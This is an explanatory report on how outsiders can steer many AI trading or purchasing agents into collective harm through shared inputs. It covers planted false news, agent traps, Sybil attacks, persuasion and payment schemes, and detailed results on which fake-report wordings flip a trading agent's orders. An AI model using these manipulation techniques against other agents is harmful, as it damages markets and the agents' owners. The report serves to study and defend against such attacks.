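# How an outsider can steer many obedient AI agents into collective harm through what they read

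## What this kind of manipulation is and what it requires

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that gathers information and acts on it to pursue a goal set by its owner, for example by buying a part, placing a trade or setting a price. Agents with different owners often read the same sources, such as a news feed, a market price or a product ranking. An outsider who controls none of the agents but can change what they all read may be able to steer them together and profit from the result, without any agent disobeying its owner.

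Suppose 500 companies each run a purchasing agent instructed to find the best supplier for 100 valves. Five suppliers make the valve at the same price and quality, and each can produce 15,000. With accurate information, the agents spread their orders about evenly, so each supplier gets orders for about 10,000 valves. Then one supplier doctors the comparison site that all 500 agents consult, so that its valves appear to fail half as often as anyone else's. Every agent orders from that supplier, which now has orders for 50,000 valves but can make only 15,000. It raises its price and delivers late, and its four rivals lose all their business. Yet each agent followed its instructions and chose well given the evidence it had.

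### The problem in symbols

Write a_i for the action of agent i. The agent acts by a rule

a_i = π_i(s, x_i)

where s is the shared input, which many agents read, and x_i is the agent's private information, such as its budget, its stock and its owner's preferences. The rule π_i bundles together the agent's model and its instructions. The manipulator, an outsider who does not control the agents but can change something they read or respond to, has a payoff V(a_1, …, a_n) that depends on all the actions together. From the versions of s within reach, the manipulator picks the one that makes V largest after the cost of the fakery.

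Each action a_i is right only in the sense that, of the actions open to agent i, it has the best expected result for the owner, given s, x_i and what the agent could reasonably believe about the reliability of s. An agent that trades on an obvious forgery is not acting reasonably, and its failure is an ordinary defect in one product. The harder case is compliant agents, which follow their instructions and act reasonably on the information they have. What counts as reasonable is partly an empirical matter, and people who read the same forged page will disagree about it.

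### Four requirements

This kind of manipulation requires access to an input the agents share, a predictable response from the agents, responses that combine into a larger effect, and a way for the outsider to gain from that effect.

An attacker may need little access to the agents. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) study language-model agents that trade shares. They assume an attacker who can only post text on a public channel from which the agent's news pipeline collects, does not know the agent's model or instructions, and cannot break into a major news agency. The post still has to reach the agent, and a pipeline may pass on only the top few headlines per share per day.

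The manipulator also needs to guess fairly well how the agents will respond, but doesn't need to see their code. Anyone can guess that an agent told to treat news as evidence will lean towards selling on bad news. The same guess covers more agents when the agents are similar. Hammond, Chan and colleagues expect this similarity in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), because few firms can afford to build leading models and many agents will run on a small number of similar ones.

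Changing many agents' decisions has no collective effect if the changes cancel out. The doctored site would have moved far fewer orders if half the purchasing agents had distrusted a supplier with suspiciously good figures, or if many of their owners had held long contracts elsewhere. The pile-up is possible only because the agents share an input. If 500 agents chose at random and independently among five equal suppliers, each supplier would get 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 9, so all 500 would practically never choose the same one. After the first wave, agents that can see a queue forming may go elsewhere, which weakens the effect, whereas agents that sell because the price has fallen will strengthen it.

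The gain requirement is easy to overlook because an attack can do damage without earning the attacker anything. Wang and Saxena describe how an attacker could profit by selling a share short (a bet that its price will fall), publishing the false bad news, and buying the share back after the agents have sold. But that takes money and a brokerage account, and the attacker in their threat model has neither. Someone who can only post could therefore hurt a market and have no way to profit from it. For a saboteur who wants only the damage, V equals the harm, so causing the harm is enough to meet this requirement.

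### What it is not

Prompt injection means planting instructions in content so that an agent drops its owner's goal and follows them instead. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* explains that anyone who can write a public review, post a comment or send a calendar invitation can hide a command there. Information injection means planting false evidence that contains no instructions. The agent acts on this evidence while still following its own instructions and pursuing its goal, "without breaking any of its own rules", as Wang and Saxena put it.

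A filter can search for text that gives the agent orders, but a fabricated report of a chief executive's arrest can have exactly the same form as a true one. Wang and Saxena conclude that no filter that looks at content alone can separate the two. Telling them apart requires provenance, meaning verifiable evidence of where the report came from, or a check against the agent's own view of the market. A firm attachment to the goal doesn't help either, because it makes an agent ignore a stray command but act on relevant news. This may be why false information changed decisions about four and a half times as often as planted commands did in their trials, whose reference agent ran on GPT-4o-mini.

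Some content could be either evidence or an instruction, such as a vendor's recommendation or a next step that a tool suggests. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) examines attackers who corrupt what an agent's tools return, including these suggested steps. Over 11,000 runs on five agents, robustness against poisoned content gave no protection against traps built from suggested steps. A workable test is to treat a suggestion as evidence if the agent weighs it in pursuit of its own goal, and as an instruction if the agent abandons that goal to comply.

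Agents can also do collective harm with no outsider involved. Pricing programs that each seek profit for their own owner can settle on a supracompetitive price, which is higher than competing firms would reach if each simply maximised its own current profit. Hammond and colleagues point to documented cases in German petrol retailing and in the "buy box", the most prominent offer on a product page, at the largest online marketplace in Belgium and the Netherlands. The sellers who run the programs gain in such cases, whereas manipulation benefits an outsider and may harm the agents' owners, as it does the valve buyers. An outsider could also combine the two by supplying the signal that pricing agents use to coordinate, and then the outsider and the sellers would both profit at the customers' expense.

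Accidental herding follows the same arithmetic, but nobody chose s. A data vendor publishes a wrong figure by mistake, thousands of agents act on it, and the market moves sharply. An observer with only the price record might not be able to tell this from an attack. Variety among the agents helps in both cases, but provenance checks don't catch a mistake from a genuine source.

### Why tests of single agents can miss it

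A normal test gives one agent a task and checks what it does. Hammond and colleagues object that developers build and test today's systems in isolation, although a system in a network can "function as intended locally while contributing to significant harms globally". In the notation above, the test checks a_i against s and x_i, but the harm depends on the whole list a_1, …, a_n.

Tests that include an attack get closer. Wang and Saxena count an attack as successful whenever the planted item A changes the agent's decision π, so that π(m, x ⊕ A) ≠ π(m, x), where m is the market data, x is the ordinary news and ⊕ means "added to". This measures one agent's response well, but by itself it doesn't show whether ten thousand agents would trade in the same direction within the same minute, or whether other traders would absorb what they sold.

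In the valve example, all five suppliers were equally good, so even an evaluator who knew the full truth about them would find nothing wrong with agent i's choice. One company that orders 100 valves from the favoured supplier gets valves as good as any, on time. The loss appears only when the other 499 companies do the same. *AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind paper (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, 2026), compares such behaviour to littering and aggressive driving, which a community can tolerate from one person but not from everybody.

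### Where the idea comes from

The report by Hammond and colleagues, which the Cooperative AI Foundation published in February 2025, sorts failures among AI agents by what the agents want and what we want from them. Agents with the same goal may fail to cooperate (miscoordination), agents with different goals may fail to cooperate (conflict), and agents that should compete may cooperate (collusion). The report doesn't treat steering by an outsider as a separate category, but its seven "risk factors" include the ingredients. The main ones are the correlated failures of agents built on the same models and "multi-agent security", which covers weaknesses that arise only when many agents interact. One of the report's proposed remedies is information design, which means influencing what agents do by deliberately structuring what they learn, as a manipulator does for private ends.

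Matija Franklin and Joel Leibo contributed to that report and then to *AI Agent Traps*, which focuses on the outsider. An agent trap is online content built to misdirect the AI agents that read it. Franklin and colleagues classify traps by whether they target the agent's perception, reasoning, memory or actions, the dynamics among many agents, or the human overseer. They call traps that target the dynamics among many agents "systemic traps" and describe five types, some better supported by evidence than others.

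| Systemic trap | What the outsider does | Evidence that Franklin and colleagues cite |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion | Broadcasts a signal that sends similar agents after the same limited resource | Game theory and studies of learning agents; the false headline that sets off a mass sale is a scenario |
| Interdependence cascade | Disturbs a fragile balance so that each agent's reaction provokes the next | The 2010 Flash Crash as a precedent; a malicious image that spread from agent to agent in an experiment |
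| Tacit collusion | Plants a public signal around which pricing agents coordinate | Pricing algorithms that learned to collude unaided; no case with a planted signal |
| Compositional fragments | Splits a harmful payload into innocent-looking pieces that cooperating agents reassemble | Related attacks on language models; "more hypothetical" |
| Sybil attack | Runs many fake identities to sway a group | Demonstrations on navigation apps and on groups of language models |

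Only the Sybil attack has demonstrations that fit its own definition. In the navigation case, researchers fed an app false traffic data from fake "ghost riders", which can direct real drivers into one chokepoint. This closely resembles the valve example, since the drivers take a sensible route given the map they see. In the language-model case, fake agents posing as independent voices pushed a group towards a wrong consensus. The spreading image and the split payload are real concerns too, but both work by corrupting agents with planted commands, so they provide little evidence about compliant agents.

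Franklin makes a stronger claim in a post quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*, saying that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks. That is defensible for the six broad classes but too strong for the five systemic types, which the paper itself describes as part of "a more theoretical attack surface". Wang and Saxena's experiments have since provided some evidence for congestion traps by showing that a false headline changes a trading agent's decision, but a synchronised sale by many deployed agents, set off on purpose, remains hypothetical.

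### Where such agents work in late 2026

Software was setting prices well before language models could, and the petrol and marketplace cases involved that older software. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues found only a handful of studies of collusion among language-model agents.

Agents spread to retail trading and shopping later, and did so quickly. In May 2026 the American broker Robinhood let customers connect their own AI agents to its platform. *Robinhood is Now Open to Agents* (Robinhood, 2026) describes agents that trade shares from a separate account and others that shop with a virtual payment card. The company suggests that an investor's agent might monitor analyst upgrades in semiconductors, a trader's might buy shares that have fallen too far, and a pet owner's might look on Amazon for a five-star dog toy under $30. Thousands of agents can read the same analyst ratings, share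 prices and customer reviews.

In late September Robinhood added its own agents and planned to give all of its roughly 29 million customers access, according to Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*. The version Roberts saw offered two models from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and customers get free use of the same outside data providers for a limited time. About 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for agents they connected themselves, which is a better guide to use than the number with access. Roberts also reports nearly 30 million agent transactions a day on the platform, or about 200 for each of those accounts, so the figure probably includes requests for data as well as trades. eToro, Public and Coinbase also let customers connect agents, and The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) adds the German broker Scalable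 Capital.

The available safeguards mostly protect one customer from one agent. Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, lists a separate account for the agent and customer approval of each trade, which is on by default. It marks continuous and scheduled trading as "coming soon". Approval is the most important safeguard against a false headline because a person must review the order before it is placed, though a customer who has seen the same headline may well approve it. A separate account limits its owner's losses but doesn't limit how many accounts trade the same way at once. Robinhood also states that it does not supervise, monitor or audit the third-party agents. The News International reports a warning from FINRA, the American brokerage industry's own regulator, that trading agents can act beyond their authority, but an agent steered through a shared input can contribute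 to collective harm without doing so.

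## What an outsider can achieve in theory with information and promises

The supplier in the valve example lied. False evidence can increase an outsider's influence, but economists and game theorists have shown that an outsider can steer agents surprisingly far without lying, even when the agents reason correctly and know what the outsider wants. These results depend on the outsider having certain advantages that a real manipulator may lack.

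### Persuasion with an honest signal

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) ask when a sender can change what a receiver does just by choosing what the receiver will learn. The sender picks a signal, a rule that sets the probability of each message in each state of the world. The receiver knows the rule, sees the message, updates its beliefs correctly and does what is best for itself. Their example is a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to put before a judge, but the same numbers apply to a supplier.

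Suppose buyers think that supplier A is better than its rival with probability 0.3, and buy from A only if that probability is at least 0.5. With no further information, nobody buys from A. If a comparison site always tells the truth, buyers choose A 30% of the time. But suppose the site wants A to sell, and commits itself to recommending A whenever A is better and also 3/7 of the time when A is worse. A recommendation then appears with probability

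0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

and the probability that a recommended A really is better is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. That is just enough, so buyers follow every recommendation and purchases rise from 0 to 60%. The buyers know the rule and the motive behind it, and they have made no mistake.

The site can't do better than this, because the buyers' beliefs after the message must average out to the belief they started with (here 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that correct reasoning imposes no other limit. The best rule therefore leaves buyers just convinced enough to buy when the site recommends A, and certain that A is worse when it doesn't. If the site instead recommended A half the time when it was worse, buyers' belief after a recommendation would fall to 0.3/0.65, or 0.46, and none of them would buy.

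On average, this leaves an individual buyer no worse off than having no site at all. A buyer that ignores the site and always picks the rival chooses correctly 70% of the time. A buyer that follows the site is right in half of the 60% of cases with a recommendation and in all of the other 40%, which also comes to 70%. The site gets all the benefit of the information, but a buyer that reasons correctly can't lose from a signal on average, because it can always ignore it. Any harm beyond this has to come from the way many buyers' choices combine.

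The chance that everyone buys from A at once depends on whether the buyers all see the same message. Suppose there are 500 buyers. If the site draws a separate recommendation for each, about 214 buy from A when A is worse. If it publishes one recommendation for everyone, either all 500 buy from A or none do. The average is 300 purchases either way, but the chance that all 500 buy is 60% with a shared recommendation and 30% with separate ones, because separate recommendations almost never all favor A unless A is better. A manipulator who profits only if everyone buys should therefore prefer a shared message. One who needs 214 orders would do better with private messages, because it could send them to 214 randomly chosen buyers whenever A is worse and get its orders every time.

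A public message works less well than private ones when buyers differ in how much convincing they need. Suppose half of them need a probability of 0.5 before they buy and the other half need 0.75. With private messages, the site can sell to the first group 60% of the time and to the second 40% of the time, for an average of 50%. With one public message, the best it can do is sell to everybody 40% of the time. The manipulator loses less by using a public message when the buyers are more alike.

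These calculations assume that the value of a purchase doesn't depend on how many others make it. Buyers who realised that a public recommendation would overload supplier A would require more than 0.5 before following it.

The result also depends on commitment. Even after learning that A is worse, the site would prefer to recommend it. Buyers who expect that will learn nothing from a recommendation and won't buy. Kamenica and Gentzkow rule this out by assuming that the sender cannot distort or hide what the test finds. They consider this reasonable where the law requires disclosure, where a rating agency commits to a scoring procedure, or where receivers can watch the test themselves. They also prove that a sender who cannot commit gains no more than one who can, so 60% is the upper limit for any sender whose messages the buyers interpret correctly. Deception could exceed that limit, since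 a forged rating that every buyer trusted could sell A to all of them.

### A promise that costs nothing

An outsider can also change what the agents stand to gain. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, study an outsider whose only power is that the agents believe its promises to pay. It cannot change the rules of the game, forbid any action or fine anyone. Each agent need only avoid dominated choices, those for which some other choice does at least as well whatever happens and sometimes does better.

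Imagine two agents choosing a platform on which their companies will trade with each other. They need to choose the same one, and B is the better platform. Each cell gives agent 1's payoff, then agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1 chooses B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now the owner of platform A credibly promises 3 to any agent that chooses A while the other chooses B. If the other agent chooses B, an agent gets 3 by choosing A and 2 by choosing B. If the other agent chooses A, it gets 1 by choosing A and 0 by choosing B. A is better either way, so both agents choose it. Each gets 1, though each would have got 2 if both had chosen B. The owner pays nothing because the promise applies only when the agents choose differently.

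The same trick can help the agents. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's example, two agents choose between a fast and a slow service provider, and they slow each other down if they pick the same one. The outsider promises 10 to agent 1 if both pick the fast provider and 10 to agent 2 if both pick the slow one. Agent 1 then always picks the fast provider and agent 2 always picks the slow one. Neither condition is met, so the outsider again pays nothing.

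Their first theorem gives the price of bringing about any outcome z:

k(z) = Σ_i max over x_i of [U_i(x_i, z_−i) − U_i(z_i, z_−i)]

Here U_i is agent i's payoff, x_i is any action open to it, and z_−i is what the others do in the target outcome. The price is the sum of what each agent could gain by departing from the target alone. When the target is for both to choose A, an agent's payoff falls from 1 to 0 if it departs alone, so the price is zero. Getting agent 1 to choose A and agent 2 to choose B would cost 3, since agent 1 could gain 2 by switching and agent 2 could gain 1.

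The price is therefore zero exactly when the target is a Nash equilibrium, an outcome that no agent would gain by leaving on its own. The outsider can move agents from a good equilibrium to a bad one for free, but it has to pay for an outcome that some agent would otherwise gain by leaving. *Game Implementation* (2022) extends this result to sets of actions. An outsider can confine each agent to a set of actions at no cost exactly when no agent would gain by leaving its own set while the others stay in theirs.

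A defence that looks for false information would not detect this scheme, because the promise is genuine. But the scheme costs the owner nothing only if every agent complies. Suppose the owner promises 500 agents that any agent choosing A will be paid if at least one other agent chooses B. If one faulty agent still chooses B and the rest choose A, the owner owes 499 payments.

The argument also assumes that the agents decide separately. If the two agents could sign a binding agreement, they would both choose B and share 4, which is more than the promised 3 they would collect by choosing differently. Two copies of one model might both choose B without an agreement if each expected the other to make the same choice, because they would then be choosing between 1 each and 2 each.

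### Steering agents that learn

Many automated bidders and pricing programs don't work out the best choice in advance. They try things and do more of what has paid. The usual yardstick for such a learner is its regret, the gap between what it earned and what the best single action would have earned if it had chosen that action every time:

Reg(T) = max over a of Σ_t u_t(a) − Σ_t u_t(a_t)

The sums run over T rounds, u_t(a) is the payoff action a would have given in round t, and a_t is the action the agent took. If an agent scored 60 over 100 rounds but would have scored 80 by always choosing B, its regret is 20. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

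In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2026; first version 2023), Zhang, Farina and colleagues ask whether an outsider can steer such agents to an equilibrium of its choice. The outsider, which they call a mediator, knows the game and a limit on the agents' regret, but not how the agents learn. It can observe play and make payments.

For games in which everyone moves once per round, with all payoffs between 0 and 1, the solution builds on the free promise. The mediator pays an agent 1 for choosing the target action when some other agent does not, plus a small bonus α every time the agent chooses the target action. The target action then beats every alternative by at least α, whatever the others do, so each departure from it adds at least α to the agent's regret. Agents with low regret therefore rarely depart from the target action, and the mediator rarely has to make the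 larger payment.

If the mediator expects a long game, it can set α low. When regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, T, the average payment and the share of rounds off target both fall in proportion to T^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, both are 10% after 10,000 rounds and 1% after 100 million.

The mediator's total payments still keep growing, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget is enough in general. In their proof, two agents need to match and are both choosing A, while the mediator wants both to choose B. Whenever the mediator's offers leave "both choose A" as an equilibrium, the agents play it. When they don't, the agents respond with some combination that costs the mediator more than 1/2. A budget of 100 therefore runs out after at most 200 such rounds, and the agents return to A permanently. Their regret stays within the allowed limit throughout.

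Those agents are contrived, since they look up the current offers and go back to A whenever they can. The proof rules out a fixed budget that works on every no-regret learner, but an ordinary learner might well stay at B once everyone was there. In the paper's experiments, which used one standard learning algorithm on benchmark games such as a simplified poker, modest payments brought the agents to the exact target in a finite number of rounds in most cases. Games with several moves are harder to steer in theory. If the mediator sees only the moves the agents actually make, it can fail under any fixed cap on the payment per round, so the cap has to rise with the length of play.

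Payments alone also can't steer agents to every equilibrium. In another of the paper's games, two agents earn 1 each if they match and lose 1 each if they don't, and the mediator wants them to earn as little as possible. In the worst equilibrium, each flips a coin and earns nothing on average. Payments that shrink towards zero can't keep them there. If the mediator can also give each agent a private recommendation, it can steer them to this equilibrium and to a much wider class of equilibria, which includes the outcomes that a sender can produce by persuasion. The "desired" equilibrium in the title is the one the mediator wants, and the mathematics is the same if the mediator is hostile.

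*A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) considers targets that aren't equilibria. Two investors can't see whether conditions are good or bad, but a mediator can, and it sends public signals to get both to invest. In some games, signals fail both alone and when combined with payments that shrink to nothing, so the mediator has to keep paying a constant amount per round. This fits the price formula above, since an outcome that agents would leave costs money every time. If the mediator announces its signalling rule before play begins, the investors start closer to the target, and the guaranteed speed of convergence improves by a constant factor.

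A mediator has to pay learners, but an outsider who trades with them may be able to take money from them. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) study a seller who faces the same learning buyer in every round. They cite earlier evidence that advertisers bidding on Bing behave largely like no-regret learners. Many standard learning algorithms are also "mean-based", meaning they almost always pick the option with the best record so far. A seller can exploit this by offering good terms until an option has a strong record, then charging more while the buyer keeps choosing it.

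In their example, the item is worth 1/4 to the buyer in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the remaining quarter. The buyer keeps a separate record of its results for each value. The best fixed price earns the seller 1/4 per round. The seller instead gives the item away for the first half of the game and charges 1 for the second half. When the item is worth 1/2, the buyer gains 1/2 per purchase in the first half, then keeps buying at a loss of 1/2 until the surplus runs out in the last round. When the item is worth 1/4, the buyer stops buying two-thirds of the way through the game. Over T rounds, the seller earns T/3, compared with T/4 from the fixed price.

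With a more elaborate menu, the seller can take almost T/2, the item's full value to the buyer. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to several mean-based buyers at once.

The overcharged buyer has no regret in the technical sense. When the item is worth 1/2, the buyer breaks even, as if it had never bought. An agent can therefore pass a reasonable-sounding performance test while a seller takes nearly all of its surplus. Braverman and colleagues also found a remedy, an algorithm that compares its results with those it would have got by acting as if it valued the item less. The seller can earn essentially no more from a buyer using this algorithm than by charging the fixed price. A simpler rule, never bidding above the item's value, helps only partly, because the seller in the example can still get 7T/24, which lies between T/4 and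 T/3.

How far this applies to language-model agents is uncertain. The theorems cover only agents that adjust to past results well enough to keep their regret low, and an agent that starts each purchase with no memory of the last one may not do this.

### What a real manipulator may lack

A large marketplace, broker or data vendor can credibly promise to pay 3 and can commit to a recommendation rule, but an anonymous account that posts to a news feed can do neither. The honest methods therefore suit established firms that agents already deal with better than an intruder who can only post text.

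Credibility can also be partial. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* describes a central bank whose messages persuade less when the bank is weaker, because firms no longer take them at face value. In the supplier example, suppose buyers know the site sometimes drops its published rule and recommends A regardless. If this happens a third of the time, the site can still sell to 60% of buyers by publishing a stricter rule, under which it recommends A only 1/7 of the time when A is worse. If it happens more than 3/7 of the time, no rule is strict enough, and sales drop abruptly from 60% to zero.

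The sender also has to know what the receivers believe. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who doesn't know the judge's starting belief. If the buyers' initial probability were 0.25 instead of 0.3, the site's original rule would leave them at 0.44 after a recommendation, and nobody would buy. A cautious site could design its rule for 0.25, but it would sell to only 53% if the true figure were 0.3.

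An outsider that doesn't know an agent's payoffs may be unable to steer it with promises, however large the rewards. Monderer and Tennenholtz give a game in which the outsider wants an agent to choose one action under one set of private circumstances and another action under a different set. The outsider can't see which set applies, so it has to make the same promise in both cases. The reward for the first action must exceed the reward for the second by at least 7 in the first case and be lower by at least 1 in the second, so no promise works for both.

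Agents built on the same few models make some of this easier, because an outsider can rent the model and see how it responds.

### Changing only what agents know

Recent models respond strongly to what they know about each other. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) put ten models into simulated markets and varied only the information in their prompts, all of which was true. Every agent had instructions to maximise its own gains. In one condition an agent also knew how the others' values or costs ranked, and in another it knew the exact figures.

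One of the markets was an auction with three buyers and three sellers of a single good. Each buyer submitted one bid and each seller one asking price, all at the same time. The rules paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair traded if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. In another market, two agents bargained over an exchange of resources. The table gives the agents' gains as a share of the most they could have achieved together.

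| Market | Model | Rankings only | Exact figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Auction | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Resource trade | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Resource trade | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Resource trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
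| Resource trade | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

The auction losses came from sellers asking too much and buyers offering too little. Suppose a seller has a cost of 20, a buyer would pay 80, and each knows the other's figure. The seller might ask for 70 while the buyer offers 30, so they don't trade, although both would gain from any price in between. With exact figures, sellers on all ten models asked for higher markups over their costs, and buyers on nine of the ten made offers further below what the good was worth to them. The price rankings still matched the right buyers with the right sellers. For Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, those pairs could have produced over 99% of the possible gains.

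Exact figures could also shift the gains from one side to the other. When one buyer and one seller exchanged up to six messages over a price, agents running on Grok 4.7 reached agreement every time if they had exact figures, compared with 80% of the time if they knew only whether a mutually beneficial price existed. But the deals became far more lopsided, with sellers taking 98.7% of the gains when they spoke first and 17.4% when they spoke second. An outsider who controlled what the agents knew and which of them spoke first could favour one side without saying anything untrue.

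The auction effect persisted when different models were mixed. Erdogan and colleagues tested all six pairings of four of the models, and every pairing did worse with exact figures, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points. In resource trade, the result depended on the task's complexity as well as the model. With ten resources to exchange instead of two, exact figures helped nine of the ten models, probably because good trades were harder to find.

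No outsider in these experiments chose the information for profit. The statistical ranges reflect variation between markets, not variation when one model repeats the same task. Still, a manipulator would have reason to find out which models it faces. On these figures, publishing everyone's exact costs and values would wreck an auction among Opus 5.5 agents but barely affect one among Sonnet 5 agents, and in a simple resource trade it would leave the Sonnet 5 agents better off.

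## Why an agent acts on false evidence while following its instructions

An outsider whose promises don't influence an agent can still post a false report. Whether that works depends on what the agent does with reports it can't check.

### One decision, from feed to order

In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, for example, Wang and Saxena built a trading agent whose software collects recent text about a stock from news sites and social media. The software puts this text into a prompt with the stock's price, its recent averages, other technical indicators, the available cash and any shares the agent already owns. The prompt also contains the owner's policy, which is to follow the trend. The agent should lean towards buying when the price is above its 20-day and 50-day averages, lean towards selling when it is below both, and hold only one stock at a time. A language model reads the prompt once and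 returns an order to buy, sell or hold, with a number of shares.

A false report enters at the first step and looks like any other news item from then on. No later step checks whether it is true.

Acting on such a report can be sensible even for an agent that doubts it. Suppose the agent owns a stock that it expects to rise by 0.5%. A report appears that would take 10% off the price if true, and the price hasn't moved yet. If p is the probability that the report is true, the expected return from keeping the stock is

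(1 − p) × 0.5% − p × 10%

which is negative whenever p is above about 4.8%. An agent that thinks the report is 90% likely to be false should therefore still sell, unless trading costs are high or it can quickly find out more. The manipulator doesn't need the agent to believe the report, only to take it seriously.

It is sometimes less clear whether the agent is strictly following its instructions. Wang and Saxena's policy has aggressive, medium and conservative versions. The medium version allows a trade when the trend is clear and either momentum or news supports it. An agent stays within that rule if it cancels a planned purchase after bad news, but stretches the rule if it buys a stock with no clear trend because of a single headline.

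### How often false news changed the order

Wang and Saxena ran this agent on GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, using historical data for 15 US stocks, including Apple, Tesla and Exxon Mobil. They placed no real orders and posted nothing in public. Over about 10,000 simulated decisions, they measured how often a planted item changed the agent's order. They wrote the items in advance and didn't adjust them to the agent's responses, to match an attacker who can only post.

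False information changed the order in 62% of trials, compared with 14% for planted instructions. False statements of fact worked best, at 79%, followed by fabricated technical indicators at 65%. Even vague claims that opinion had turned on a stock worked in 51% of trials, while the most effective type of planted instruction worked in 23%. The comparison slightly understates the effectiveness of planted instructions, because a quarter of those trials tried to make the agent misuse tools, which it doesn't have. Excluding those trials raises the rate for planted instructions to 16%, which makes false information 3.8 times as effective instead of 4.5.

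Random variation doesn't explain the changed orders. When Wang and Saxena repeated the decisions 150 times with nothing planted, the order never changed. In a set of trials built around specific kinds of event, 87% of the changed orders were the ones the false report was meant to produce, and in most of the other cases the agent cancelled a planned purchase after bad news.

These rates reflect both how responsive the agent is to news and how gullible it is. An agent that ignored all news would score zero, while one that responded properly to genuine arrests would score badly on invented ones. The experiment had no matching true reports, so it can't separate responsiveness from gullibility. The agent was also about as simple as a trading agent can be, and some teams of agents did much better.

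### Words that make a claim credible

Two false reports about senior executives changed the order for all 15 stocks in every repetition. Wang and Saxena then reworded several of their strongest items to see what the agent was responding to. In one case, removing either the named authority or the urgent wording cut the success rate from 100% to 0%, although the alleged event was the same. Describing the report as unconfirmed cut success by 60% to 80%, while changing its length made little difference.

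Giving more weight to a report that names its source is reasonable, but anyone can type the name of a government agency, and this agent couldn't contact the agency to check. The words that make a fake persuasive also appear in most genuine breaking news, so an agent that learned to ignore them would miss real events.

The drop from 100% to 0% comes from one claim about one stock, tested on a small model with five runs for each wording. This is enough to show that wording can decide the outcome, but not that removing a source would make most false reports ineffective.

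The agent did check whether the news concerned the right company. When Wang and Saxena gave it a report that named a different firm, the order changed only 7% of the time. Most of those changes involved related businesses, such as other technology firms and the chipmaker Nvidia, where news about one company can reasonably affect another.

The false report still changed the order every time when the feed contained 240 additional headlines. But those headlines were general market commentary, and none contradicted the false claim. A genuine denial from the company would be a better test, which Wang and Saxena leave for future work.

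### What the agent was about to do

The choice of stock mattered more than the technique. The success rate ranged from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon, partly because the agent had different plans for different stocks. False information changed the order 68% of the time on average for the ten stocks the agent would otherwise not have traded, compared with 48% for the five it was about to buy.

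The contrast is clearest for fabricated indicators, which succeeded 91% of the time when the agent was about to hold and 12% when it was about to buy. Wang and Saxena explain that the fake figures couldn't overturn a purchase the real indicators already supported. Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring, because the fake indicators read like signals to buy, and an agent that already plans to buy can't show that it has been persuaded to. False statements of fact had the opposite pattern, succeeding 69% of the time when the agent was about to hold and 100% when it was about to buy.

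The same scoring problem affects the comparison between good and bad news. An invented report of strong earnings changed the order 71% of the time, compared with 22% for an invented report of weak earnings. Most of the agents owned no shares, so bad news often confirmed a decision not to buy.

It also explains the agent's apparent immunity in part of a separate test on five stocks, where false information changed the order 58% of the time when the agent had no position and never when it already owned the stock. The agent was going to sell its shares anyway, so a false report that encouraged it to sell couldn't count as a success. An agent that planned to keep its shares might have been quite easy to influence.

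The attack succeeded less often when the owner chose a more cautious trading mode. Its average success rate was 70% in aggressive mode, 55% in medium and 28% in conservative. In conservative mode, the agent needed a stronger case to trade at all, so the attack never succeeded on the three stocks the agent would have left alone. On the two stocks the agent was about to buy, conservative mode gave no protection, and the success rate stayed at 70%. A cautious policy therefore protects an agent much better against being persuaded to make a trade than against being persuaded not to make one.

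### How much money one account moves

To estimate the financial effect, Wang and Saxena ran the agent day by day through two months of historical prices for six stocks. Each account held $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000. A false item that favoured buying led the agent to place about $16,000 of orders, or 80% of the account's $20,000 buying power. With a larger account, the agent would presumably have placed larger orders.

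The account's owner didn't necessarily lose money. A single false item made little difference on average. With repeated false items, accounts pushed to buy finished $1,309 ahead of where they would otherwise have been, and more than half of that gain came from one stock, Micron. Accounts pushed to sell or stay out finished $309 behind. The outsider could choose the direction of the trades but not whether they made money, so an owner who looks only at profits might never notice the manipulation.

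If 10,000 such accounts responded to the same post, they would place $160 million of orders, though this total was calculated by multiplication and not observed in a test. The agents' orders couldn't move the historical prices, which were fixed, and Wang and Saxena inferred the effects on a whole market from the behaviour of single accounts. The attacker in their model has no capital to trade with, so they also couldn't profit from those orders.

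The companion paper *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) simulates a market in which hundreds of agents can move prices, but that market is about as deep as the market for a thinly traded stock.

### Larger and newer models

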